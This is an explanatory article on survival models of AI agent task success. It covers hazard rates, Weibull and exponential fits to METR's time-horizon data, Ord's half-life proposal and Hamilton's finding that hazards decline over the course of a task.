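# Survival models of AI task success: hazard rates over task length, elapsed time and repeated attempts

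## What survival curves and hazard rates mean for AI tasks

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook from the US standards institute NIST, traces its methods to nineteenth-century insurers that had to set profitable rates for maritime and life insurance. Demographers now use the same tools to study marriages and births, and engineers use them to study when pumps and microprocessors break down.

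Since 2025, researchers have also applied survival models to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent is less likely to succeed at longer tasks, and more likely to have finished a task if it has more running time or more attempts. Both patterns resemble standard survival curves, but researchers disagree about what the resemblance means. One interpretation is that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of work in the task, and another is that this risk falls as the task goes on. Some researchers treat length only as a measure of difficulty, rather than as a period over which failures occur, and others attribute the shape of the curve to averaging over easy and hard tasks.

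### Survival, completion and hazard

*Survival Analysis*, a set of Princeton lecture slides (Rodríguez, 2018), defines the survival curve S(t) as the probability that an event has not happened by time t. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. Its complement, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability that the event has happened by time t. If the event is completing a task, F(t) is the completion curve.

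The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among those for whom it has not happened yet:

h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t)

Suppose 1,000 runs begin, 400 have not failed by minute 30, and 8 of those fail in the next minute. Those 8 are 0.8% of the original runs, but the hazard is 8/400, or 2% per minute, because it counts only the runs that had not already failed. NIST compares the hazard to a car's speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may change in the next.

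Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du, and S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The cumulative hazard H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 corresponds to a survival probability of 50%, and one of 2.3 to 10%. Any one of S, h and H determines the other two.

Attempts come in whole numbers, and for them the hazard is an ordinary probability. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, gives the example of couples trying to conceive, where the unit of time is the menstrual cycle. The hazard in cycle j is the probability of conceiving in that cycle for a couple who have not conceived earlier. To get through n cycles without conceiving, a couple must fail in the first, then in the second having failed in the first, and so on, which makes the survival probability a product:

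S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Survival models can include people or tasks for which the event never happens. In *Survival Models*, Rodríguez gives the example of marriage, where the share of people still single falls with age but levels off above zero because some people never marry. The survival curve and the hazard still make sense, but an average waiting time for the whole population does not. Similarly, if an agent can never solve a quarter of the tasks in a set, its completion curve levels off at 75% however long it runs. Rodríguez also warns that the hazard among people who eventually marry is always higher than the hazard in the whole population, so an analyst has to state which group a hazard describes. The same applies to a completion hazard calculated only from tasks the agent eventually solved.

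Naming the event is just as important. A failure hazard is the hazard of an error that ends the task. A completion hazard is the hazard of reaching a correct solution, so a higher value is better.

### Three families of curve

Most of the work on AI agents uses one of three formulas.

| Curve | S(t) | Hazard h(t) | Behaviour of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | Constant |
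| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)^κ) | (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1) | Falls if κ < 1, constant if κ = 1, rises if κ > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β) | βF(t)/t | Falls throughout if β ≤ 1; rises and then falls if β > 1 |

The exponential curve has a single parameter, the constant hazard rate λ. Survival drops by half every (ln 2)/λ units of time, which is the curve's half-life. The curve is memoryless, meaning that something that has survived to time t has the same chance of surviving any further period as something that has just started. Rodríguez considers the curve central to the theory but "probably too simple to be useful in applications in its own right".

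The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ. Each doubling of t multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1), so the hazard falls by about 29% per doubling when κ = 0.5 and doubles when κ = 2. The scale s is the time by which 63% of events have happened, whatever the shape. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years, and since the shape is above 1, an old pump is more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. A shape below 1 describes products with early defects, because the faulty ones break soon and the survivors then break at a lower rate.

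For the log-logistic curve, T50 is the time at which survival reaches 50%, and β sets how steeply the curve falls around it. Far out on the curve the hazard is close to β/t, so it halves with each doubling of t. The logarithm of the odds of survival is a straight line in log t:

ln[S(t)/(1 − S(t))] = −β ln(t/T50)

This property makes the log-logistic curve identical to an ordinary logistic regression on the logarithm of time.

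The three curves can agree at one point and differ widely elsewhere. For example, suppose an exponential curve, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5 and a log-logistic curve with β = 1 all pass through 50% at 60 minutes. Their survival probabilities are then 84%, 71% and 80% at 15 minutes, and 6%, 25% and 20% at four hours.

### Human time, running time and attempts

Writers on AI agents put three different quantities on the horizontal axis, and sometimes slide from one to another.

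Human time is how long a skilled person needs to complete a task. It measures the task's length and is fixed before any agent attempts the task. In a survival analysis over human time, the event is failure, and S(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks of length t, which falls as t grows. Ord (2025) introduced this reading in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and gave each agent a half-life, explicitly measured in human time rather than clock time.

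The agent's running time can be measured in minutes, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The event is usually completion, so the curve of interest is F(t), which rises over time. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) uses this axis, with T as an agent's time to completion on a given task. Its model allows for right-censoring, which means that observation stops before the event. A run that hits its token limit without a solution is right-censored because we can't tell whether the agent would have finished later.

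The third axis is the number of attempts. The event is again completion, and the success curve again rises. Attempts are counted in whole numbers, so the discrete hazard applies.

Human time and running time are easy to confuse because both can be measured in hours. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, publishes "time horizons" for agents. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may have spent twenty minutes on a task that takes a person two hours. METR does not publish exact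 running times, which vary greatly with the company that serves the model.

Whether a falling hazard is good for the agent's user also depends on the axis. A failure hazard that falls with human time would be good, because the later minutes of a long task would be safer for the agent than the early ones. A completion hazard that falls with running time is bad, since each further hour brings less chance of a solution. The same Weibull curve with κ below 1 can describe either case.

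### Repeated attempts and the exponential curve

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and each attempt is a fresh run with no memory of the others. The completion hazard is then p every time, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − exp(−λn), with λ = −ln(1 − p)

This is the same exponential curve, with attempts in place of minutes. With p = 0.05, λ is 0.051 and the half-life is 13.5 attempts, so a user needs 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of at least one success. With p = 0.5, the half-life is one attempt.

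Pass@n is the probability of at least one success in n attempts, and pass^n is the probability that all n succeed. (Papers usually write k instead of n.) For a single task, pass^n equals p^n, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. This is also an exponential curve in n, with the first failure as the event and a failure hazard of 1 − p per attempt. An agent with p = 0.9 has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or rather unreliable depending on the measure.

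With only a handful of runs, plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate of these quantities. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes the usual remedy for pass^n, which is to divide the number of sets of n runs in which every run succeeded by the number of all sets of n runs. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of six, 3 of the 15 pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/15, or 20%, whereas squaring the success rate would give 25%. Another 3 pairs contain two failures, which leaves 12 with at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 12/15, or 80%.

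Each formula here applies to a single task. A benchmark's pass@n averages over many tasks with different values of p, and an average of different exponential curves is not exponential.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Most of the argument over hazard rates in AI concerns one dataset, which METR began collecting for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

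METR first measured how long people take on the 170 tasks in its 2025 suite. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and ranged from one minute to about 30 hours. Another seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, and the other 66 were single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed on the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for success and for speed. METR staff timed themselves on the short questions. In total, the team drew on more than 800 human attempts lasting 2,529 hours.

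A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times humans took to complete it, which is an average computed on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues chose it because human times are spread roughly evenly on that scale. For 21 tasks they had no successful human attempts, so they used their own estimates. They counted each research problem as eight hours long.

The average human times exclude failed attempts, although people failed often on the HCAST tasks (286 of roughly 460 attempts succeeded). In a list of cautions that METR later published, one of the paper's main authors points out that a survival analyst would treat someone who gives up after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours, which would lengthen the measured task times. The team left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent, such as boredom or a pay scheme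 that rewarded giving up early. The exclusion affects long tasks most, because their human success rate was often below 50%.

Human time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues took real issues from METR's own code, the code's maintainers fixed them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. Horizons therefore refer to the time a competent newcomer would take. On the shortest ordinary tasks, which take 5 to 15 minutes, a newcomer may spend between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

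In the 2025 work, each agent made about eight separate runs at each task. METR now uses six, each with a limit on tokens and time, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Every run is scored as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the team sets a threshold at human performance and counts anything below it as a failure, so partial progress on a hard research problem usually scores zero. Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, at 59 minutes with this rule and nearly two hours with graded scores.

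Finally the team fitted a curve for each agent, by logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

Pr(success) = σ(β(ln T50 − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Substituting the second expression into the first gives 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), the log-logistic curve. The regression estimates β and T50 for each agent, and T50 is the 50% time horizon. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit. METR's regressions often use base-2 logarithms. Zhao converts the fitted slope to β by dropping the minus sign and dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, so a slope of −0.6 per doubling of task length gives a β of 0.87.

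Other horizons can be read from the same curve. T80 is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 80%, and T99 is the time at which it is 99%. Because the curve has only two parameters, these horizons cannot all vary independently. METR notes that when a model improves on long tasks it solves a fifth of the time, its 80% horizon can fall, because the better results on those tasks flatten the whole curve.

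Kwa and colleagues took their method from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of test questions. They measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and did not present their work as survival analysis. Ord later made that connection by treating human time as a clock rather than a difficulty scale.

### One length per task, one outcome per run

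An engineer testing the reliability of a hundred pumps records when each one stops. In METR's data, each task has one length and each run is recorded only as a success or failure, so the data doesn't include when during a task an agent failed.

Survival analysis can handle records that show whether a run failed but not exactly when. NIST, for example, describes tests in which the engineer knows only the interval in which a part failed. Under the survival reading, a failed run on a 60-minute task means that a fatal error occurred somewhere between minute 0 and minute 60 of human time, and a successful run means that none occurred before minute 60. A curve drawn through such data can slope smoothly downwards, but the slope comes entirely from comparing success rates on different groups of tasks, such as 60-minute tasks and 120-minute tasks.

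Reading the curve as the history of a single run requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. The difficulty, Zhao writes, is that "horizon data never observe a task at two lengths." A two-hour debugging job might begin with an easy hour of reading, or it might go wrong in the first five minutes because of a bad plan that only shows up at the end. Kwa and colleagues had failed runs sorted by type, and found that 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, while 16 of 32 failures by the later model o1 came from giving up too soon. Those labels don't show how far into the task, measured in human time, each mistake occurred.

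*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) has richer records because it observes agents at every step of episodes that last up to 20 steps. It notes the step at which each agent first makes a "claim", which ends the episode. Agents that never claim are right-censored at step 20. The hazard at step 7, for example, is the number of agents that claim at step 7 divided by the number that had not claimed before it. The study also computes the area under the survival curve up to step 20, which is the average number of steps agents went without claiming. Because a claim is neither the completion of a task nor an error in one, these results don't bear directly on time horizons.

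### What happens when unlike tasks go into one curve

The hazard rate can fall across a set of tasks without falling for any single task. For example, an agent might attempt 2,000 tasks, with a 0.5 chance of success per attempt on 1,000 of them and a 0.05 chance on the rest. It retries each task until it succeeds, starting afresh each time. The expected counts are as follows.

| Attempt | Easy tasks unsolved before it | Hard tasks unsolved before it | Tasks solved on it | Pooled completion hazard |
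|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 500 | 950 | 298 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 250 | 903 | 170 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 125 | 857 | 105 | 10.7% |

The pooled hazard falls because the mix of unsolved tasks changes, not because the agent gets worse. Each easy task keeps its hazard of 50% and each hard task its hazard of 5%, but easy tasks make up half of the unsolved pool at the first attempt, 34% at the second and 22% at the third. As the easy tasks run out, the pooled hazard approaches 5%.

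The agent can be expected to solve 70% of the tasks within ten attempts. Using the first-attempt success rate of 27.5% as the chance of success on every attempt at every task would give 1 − 0.725^10, or 96%. The chance that two attempts at a randomly chosen task both succeed is 12.6%, well above the 7.6% that comes from squaring 27.5%, because most double successes come from the easy half.

A Weibull curve fitted to the pooled completions would have a shape below 1, although the shape within every task is exactly 1. Here κ denotes the shape fitted across many tasks, and k denotes the shape of the hazard within one task. The tasks differ in what survival analysts call frailty, an unobserved multiplier on the hazard. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, a task with frailty θ has the survival curve S(t)^θ. The easy tasks in the table above have 13.5 times the frailty of the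 hard ones. High frailty means a task is easy there, because the event is completion, but it means a task is hard on the human-time axis, where the event is failure.

The same sorting can happen with human time, as Ord noted in a footnote to the half-life paper. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average failure hazard across them seems to decline even when each task's hazard is constant. METR's tasks of similar length certainly differ from each other. METR reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the agent's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would have all given the same result on only about 3% of them. The tasks it always failed are harder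 to interpret, because an agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of failing all six runs.

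## The constant-hazard view: an agent has a half-life

In a May 2025 discussion of METR's time horizons, Ord asked why an AI agent that can do an eight-hour task should struggle with a sixteen-hour task, which might be just one eight-hour task after another. He proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

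### From subtasks to an exponential curve

Ord's argument begins with a task that consists of N subtasks of equal length. The agent has to succeed at every one, because failing any subtask fails the whole task. If it succeeds at each subtask with probability q, regardless of how the others went, it completes the task with probability q^N. Suppose a person needs d minutes for each subtask. A task with a human time of t minutes then contains t/d subtasks, and

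S(t) = q^(t/d) = exp(−λt), with λ = −ln(q)/d

If an agent has a constant failure hazard of λ per minute of human time, its chance of success falls exponentially with task length. For example, an agent that succeeds at 89% of ten-minute subtasks has about a 50% chance of succeeding at six in a row, so its half-life is about an hour.

The subtasks don't have to be equal. In the more general version of the argument, the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on its total human time, however one divides it up. The success probabilities of consecutive stretches then multiply:

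S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

Exponential curves are the only falling curves for which the chance of success at a task of length a + b equals the chance at length a times the chance at length b, for all a and b. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has an 89.1% chance of completing a ten-minute task, and a 50% chance of completing six in a row. Its chance of completing a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks is also 50% (79.4% × 63.0%).

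When a and b are equal, the formula gives the rule of thumb that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 81% of two-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

Ord took the apparent fit of this curve as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weaker, because the hazard λ includes only errors that the agent never repairs. An agent that repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would also have an exponential curve, with a longer half-life, as long as the remaining mistakes ended the task at a steady rate.

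Ord thought a memoryless curve would be surprising for a reasoning agent, which might benefit from what it had learned or suffer from its accumulated errors.

### Horizons at other success rates

With a constant hazard, one time horizon determines all the others. Setting exp(−λT) equal to p gives a horizon of −ln(p)/λ at success rate p. The ratio of the horizons at success rates p and q is therefore

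T_p/T_q = ln(p)/ln(q)

The hazard cancels out, so the ratio is the same for every agent.

| Success rate | Horizon relative to T50 | Horizon if T50 is 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| 80% | 0.322 (about 1/3) | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 5 seconds |

Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the horizon by about ten, because −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε when the failure probability ε is small. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

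Nobody has been able to check the bottom rows of this table properly. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero. The short horizons are therefore extrapolated from the middle of the curve, where the data is much better.

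### The evidence in 2025

Ord compared the predicted ratio with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. METR later put the 50% horizon of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours, and since May 2026 its list of horizons has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

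This comparison is a weak test because METR read both horizons off a fitted log-logistic curve, so the 15-minute figure depends partly on that curve's shape. If a log-logistic curve has the same height and slope as an exponential at the 50% point, its 80% horizon is 0.37 times its 50% horizon, which would be 22 minutes here. Measured against 22 minutes, the gap is somewhat wider than in Ord's comparison. But METR's error bars on a horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so one agent's figures are weak evidence either way.

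Ord also drew exponential curves over a METR chart of success rates by task length for six agents. The exponential fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord judged it about as good overall. He reported no measure of fit and listed a formal test as further work. Since the two fits seemed about equally good, he preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two and doesn't require an explanation of why the hazard would change as a task goes on.

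METR's 50% horizon had been doubling every 212 days and its 80% horizon every 213 days, which is the same rate within the margin of error, but this doesn't show that any agent's hazard was constant. If the hazard were constant, halving it with each generation of agents would double both horizons together. But as Ord pointed out, stretching a survival curve of any shape to twice its length also doubles the horizons at every success rate, and nothing else does. Equal doubling times therefore suggest only that agents improved evenly across task lengths.

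The human results fitted the exponential less well. People in METR's study succeeded at about 50% of tasks around an hour and a half long. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, about 6% at six and about 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier failures, which would point to a weakness in the agents. He also suggested that METR's human curve could decline more slowly because it combines people of different ability, just as pooling easy and hard tasks can slow a curve's decline.

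Ord argued only that something like a constant hazard was roughly true of these agents on this set of tasks, and that it made a good baseline for measuring deviations. Whether it held elsewhere was unknown. METR's tasks were all scored automatically, involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources. AI systems also fail at some tasks that take people seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly finish rote mathematics that can take people a very long time. In February 2026, after a formal analysis of METR's data, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably isn't constant.

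### Human time as a count of subtasks

The constant-hazard view needs some reason why an agent's risk should depend on how long a person would take to do the task. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, accepts that a small chance of failure at each step partly explains why agents fail on long tasks. But it warns against assuming that human time is proportional to the number of steps an agent takes. It also argues that a simple version of the hypothesis can't explain why horizons differ so much between kinds of work. METR, for instance, found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at perception, so a minute of human time clearly doesn't carry the same risk in every kind of work.

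Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, treats human time as a noisy count of the distinct challenges in a task. Each task draws its subtasks from a large pool, and longer tasks draw more of them. If the agent cannot do a share P of the pool, its chance of completing a task with n subtasks is

S(n) = (1 − P)^n

If P is 2%, the agent completes half of the tasks with 34 subtasks and 36% of those with 50. The half-life is about 0.69/P subtasks, so halving the share of subtasks the agent cannot do doubles the half-life.

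This version allows for differences between kinds of work, because P describes an agent in a particular domain. An agent might lack 2% of the skills needed for programming and 60% of those needed to operate a graphical interface. But the theory doesn't predict either number. Sourbut's best guess is that P falls as developers train on more data relevant to the domain. If so, progress on software would transfer only weakly to areas such as robotics or medical research.

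Sourbut's curve has the same shape as Ord's, but the failures can have a different cause. In the simplest reading of Ord's model, an agent has some chance of failing at any point, so a second run at the same task might go better. In Sourbut's model, the agent may lack a skill that the task requires, in which case every run will fail. Telling these two cases apart requires repeated runs at the same task, because success rates at different task lengths can look the same in both. Sourbut also allows for subtasks that an agent completes only some of the time.

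Sourbut also gives reasons why the count might not grow in step with human time. A long task may repeat similar work, which takes a person longer but requires no new skill. It may also offer several routes to a solution. Either would make long tasks easier than the formula implies, while the need to plan and coordinate the work might make them harder. METR's definition of a task limits the repetition. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

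### Success as accumulated surprisal

In a system like that, the chance of getting one step right depends on how the earlier steps went. Cozmin Ududec, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, has a model that allows for this. In a talk, Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, divided a task into n necessary steps and defined πᵢ as the probability that the agent does step i well enough, given that it did all the earlier steps well enough. The probability of success is the product of these conditional probabilities, which one can rewrite as an exponential:

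Pr(success) = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ = exp(−Σ(−ln πᵢ))

The quantity −ln πᵢ is the surprisal of step i. It is zero for a step the agent is certain to get right and grows as success becomes less likely. If an agent has conditional success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 on three steps, the surprisals are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051. They add up to 0.380, and exp(−0.380) is 68%, the same as the product of the three probabilities. In survival analysis terms, the running total of surprisal is the cumulative hazard.

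The formula is an identity, so it holds for any task in which every step is necessary, even if the steps vary in difficulty or depend on one another. Predictions require further assumptions about how the total grows with task length. Ord's model assumes that the total grows by the same amount for every minute of human time. Ududec assumed that it grows roughly as a power α of the task's length, with noise that is small relative to the trend. An α of 1 gives the exponential curve, and other values give a Weibull curve with shape α.

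Ududec developed the model to explain patterns that METR's logistic fit had missed. Groups of agents tended to depart from METR's predicted success rates in the same way. He fitted a model in which the logarithm of accumulated surprisal depended on the agent, the task and the power α. This removed the correlations between agents, but similar correlations between tasks remained, and Ududec wasn't sure why. The fit suggests that accumulated surprisal is a useful way to describe the data, but it doesn't support a constant hazard in particular, because it let α and the effects of individual tasks vary.

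### Exponential decay outside METR's tasks

Ord had asked how far the pattern would extend to other sets of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested it on 50 problems from an online collection that combines mathematics with programming. Each problem has a single numerical answer, and the site records how long after publication each person solved it. They used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time, because slower solvers may have started late. Their data contained 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning-effort setting and sometimes extra software around it.

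For each of the 22 configurations with enough data, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six equal groups and calculated the average success rate in each. Under a constant hazard, the logarithm of the success rate should fall in a straight line as human time increases, starting from a success rate of 100% at time zero. The median R² was 0.92, where 1 means the points fall exactly on the line. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 0.994. The weakest fits were GPT-5.1 at 0.47 and GPT-5 at 0.65, and Holmes and Schmitt had no clear explanation for them. The estimated half-lives ranged from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4.

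When the fitted lines didn't have to start at 100%, they still started between 85% and 115% for 18 of the 22 configurations, which mildly supports the exponential model.

Each agent has only six points, though, and a high R² shows that a line fits them well, not that other curves would fit worse. Changing the number of groups from five to eight raised GPT-5.4's estimated half-life from 3.8 to 5.0 hours. Holmes and Schmitt also had to leave out of the test any group of problem lengths at which an agent never succeeded, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

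Their logistic fits to the same data give less support to a constant hazard. GPT-5.4 had an 80% horizon of 1.35 hours and a 50% horizon of 4.28 hours, a ratio of 0.32, as a constant hazard predicts. But for most other models without extra software, the ratio was between 0.4 and 0.6. GLM 5.1, for example, had horizons of 0.41 and 0.72 hours. Success rates for these models stayed high for longer and then dropped faster than an exponential would, the opposite of the deviation in METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice of a logistic curve accounts for some of this difference, and the uncertainty in each horizon is large.

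Even a perfect exponential fit on these problems would be weak evidence about chains of subtasks because, as Holmes and Schmitt point out, a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical simplification, after which little work remains that could go wrong. They consider the fit "encouraging but not decisive". They also cite better evidence for multiplying probabilities, from an earlier benchmark, MATH², that combines several mathematical skills in each problem. Models solved its problems at a rate close to the product of their success rates on the separate skills.

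*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used artificial tasks with a known number of necessary steps, so it didn't need human time as a proxy for that number. It tested nine models, mostly small or old by 2026 standards, on four kinds of task. An exponential curve fit 28 of the 36 combinations better than a straight line or a sudden threshold did. The exponential did worse on the task most like an agent's ordinary work, which was using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, and 87% of the time with eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the chain's length squares the success rate, which predicts 76% for sixteen links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

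## The declining-hazard view: Weibull curves fitted to the same data

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data to test Ord's proposal that the hazard is constant. A Weibull curve with κ = 1 is an exponential, which has a constant hazard, so the fitted κ indicates how far and in which direction the data depart from one. Hamilton's κ was below 1 for every AI model and for people. If the time a person needs for a task can stand in for elapsed time within it, a κ below 1 means that the failure hazard falls as the task goes on.

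### The analogy with Peto's paradox

Hamilton borrowed the idea from a puzzle in cancer biology. Richard Peto predicted that an animal's risk of cancer should grow with the number of cells in its body. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) restate this prediction in *Paradoxical indeed*, in response to critics who they think have misread it. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, so by this reasoning it should almost certainly die of cancer before reaching maturity. Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that risk does rise with size within a species, since taller people get cancer more often. Across species there is apparently no such correlation. Some biologists have recently found small increases with body mass, but Simons (2025) argues in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off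 the scale* that these don't refute the paradox, because the predicted increase was enormous.

The usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals have evolved better ways to suppress cancer. Hamilton wondered whether something similar would happen in AI, with model size in place of body mass and task length in place of lifespan. Long tasks would remain very difficult if the failure hazard stayed the same throughout a task, but would be much easier if larger models became more robust the longer they worked.

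The analogy with Peto's paradox fits only in part. Whales have a lower cancer risk per cell than smaller species. But within a single animal, Simons points out, the risk of most cancers rises with age, which would correspond to a κ above 1. Peto's paradox therefore resembles an improvement in the Weibull curve's scale more than a hazard that falls during a task.

Hamilton's other comparison, with human mortality, is closer. The risk of death is high in infancy, stays low for a long period and rises again in old age. But a Weibull hazard can't change direction. If an agent's hazard fell over the first hour of a task and rose after the fifth, a Weibull fit would average the two trends into a single κ.

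### How the fit works

Fitting the curve means finding the scale s and shape κ that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. The shape determines how quickly the negative logarithm of the success rate grows with task length:

−ln S(t) = (t/s)^κ

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 74% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. Then −ln S rises from 0.30 to 0.69, a factor of 2.3. Under a constant hazard, it would rise fourfold, in proportion to task length. Since 4^0.6 is 2.3, these two success rates imply a κ of 0.6. In Ududec's model, −ln S is the accumulated surprisal and κ corresponds to the power α.

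Hamilton estimated the uncertainty in κ in two ways. The first was a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random dataset from the original runs and refits the curve to see how much κ varies. Drawing whole tasks instead of single runs gave similar results. The second was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the AI models' parameters come from a common distribution, so an AI model with little data gets an estimate closer to the group average.

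At the end of January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Hamilton reran the analysis on 3 February with Claude Opus 4.5 added, and the findings barely changed. Long tasks are particularly useful for estimating κ because curves with the same T50 but different κ diverge there. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others, so the long-task end of each curve depends heavily on those estimates.

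### Shape and scale

Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models, a range Zhao also reports. Ord describes the models as clustered around 0.6. Each time the human time doubles, the failure hazard falls by 35% if κ is 0.37, by 24% if it is 0.6 and by only 7% if it is 0.9, so a model at the top of Hamilton's range has a nearly constant hazard.

Newer and stronger models had a larger scale, s, but their κ showed no clear trend. Hamilton and Ord both express the scale as a rate, λ, which falls as s rises. The Weibull hazard is proportional to 1/s^κ, so with κ at 0.6, doubling s cuts the hazard by about a third at every point in a task. A stable κ is consistent with the nearly equal doubling times of METR's T50 and T80. Hamilton inferred that making models larger may not be enough to make the hazard fall more steeply, and that developers might have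 to train for it.

Hamilton was cautious about this inference because the fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data. When most of the information about an agent concerns its T50, the estimated scale depends on κ. A T50 of one hour corresponds to a scale of 87 minutes if κ is 1, 111 minutes if κ is 0.6, and 162 minutes if κ is 0.37. An error in κ therefore produces an error in the scale, even when the T50 is exactly right. The weakest models also fail almost everything except the shortest tasks, so their results provide little information about the shape of their curves. Hamilton considered the result for GPT-2 uninterpretable.

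The scale also depends on the choice of tasks. After the February update, the scales of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked similar to the human one. But METR had just raised its estimate of GPT-5's T50 from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs.

### Why Ord gave up the constant hazard

Ord accepted Hamilton's conclusion on 4 February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. If the hazard were constant, some of the estimates should have been above 1, or at least close to it. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because the Weibull curve has an extra parameter and includes the constant-hazard curve as a special case, so it always fits at least as well.

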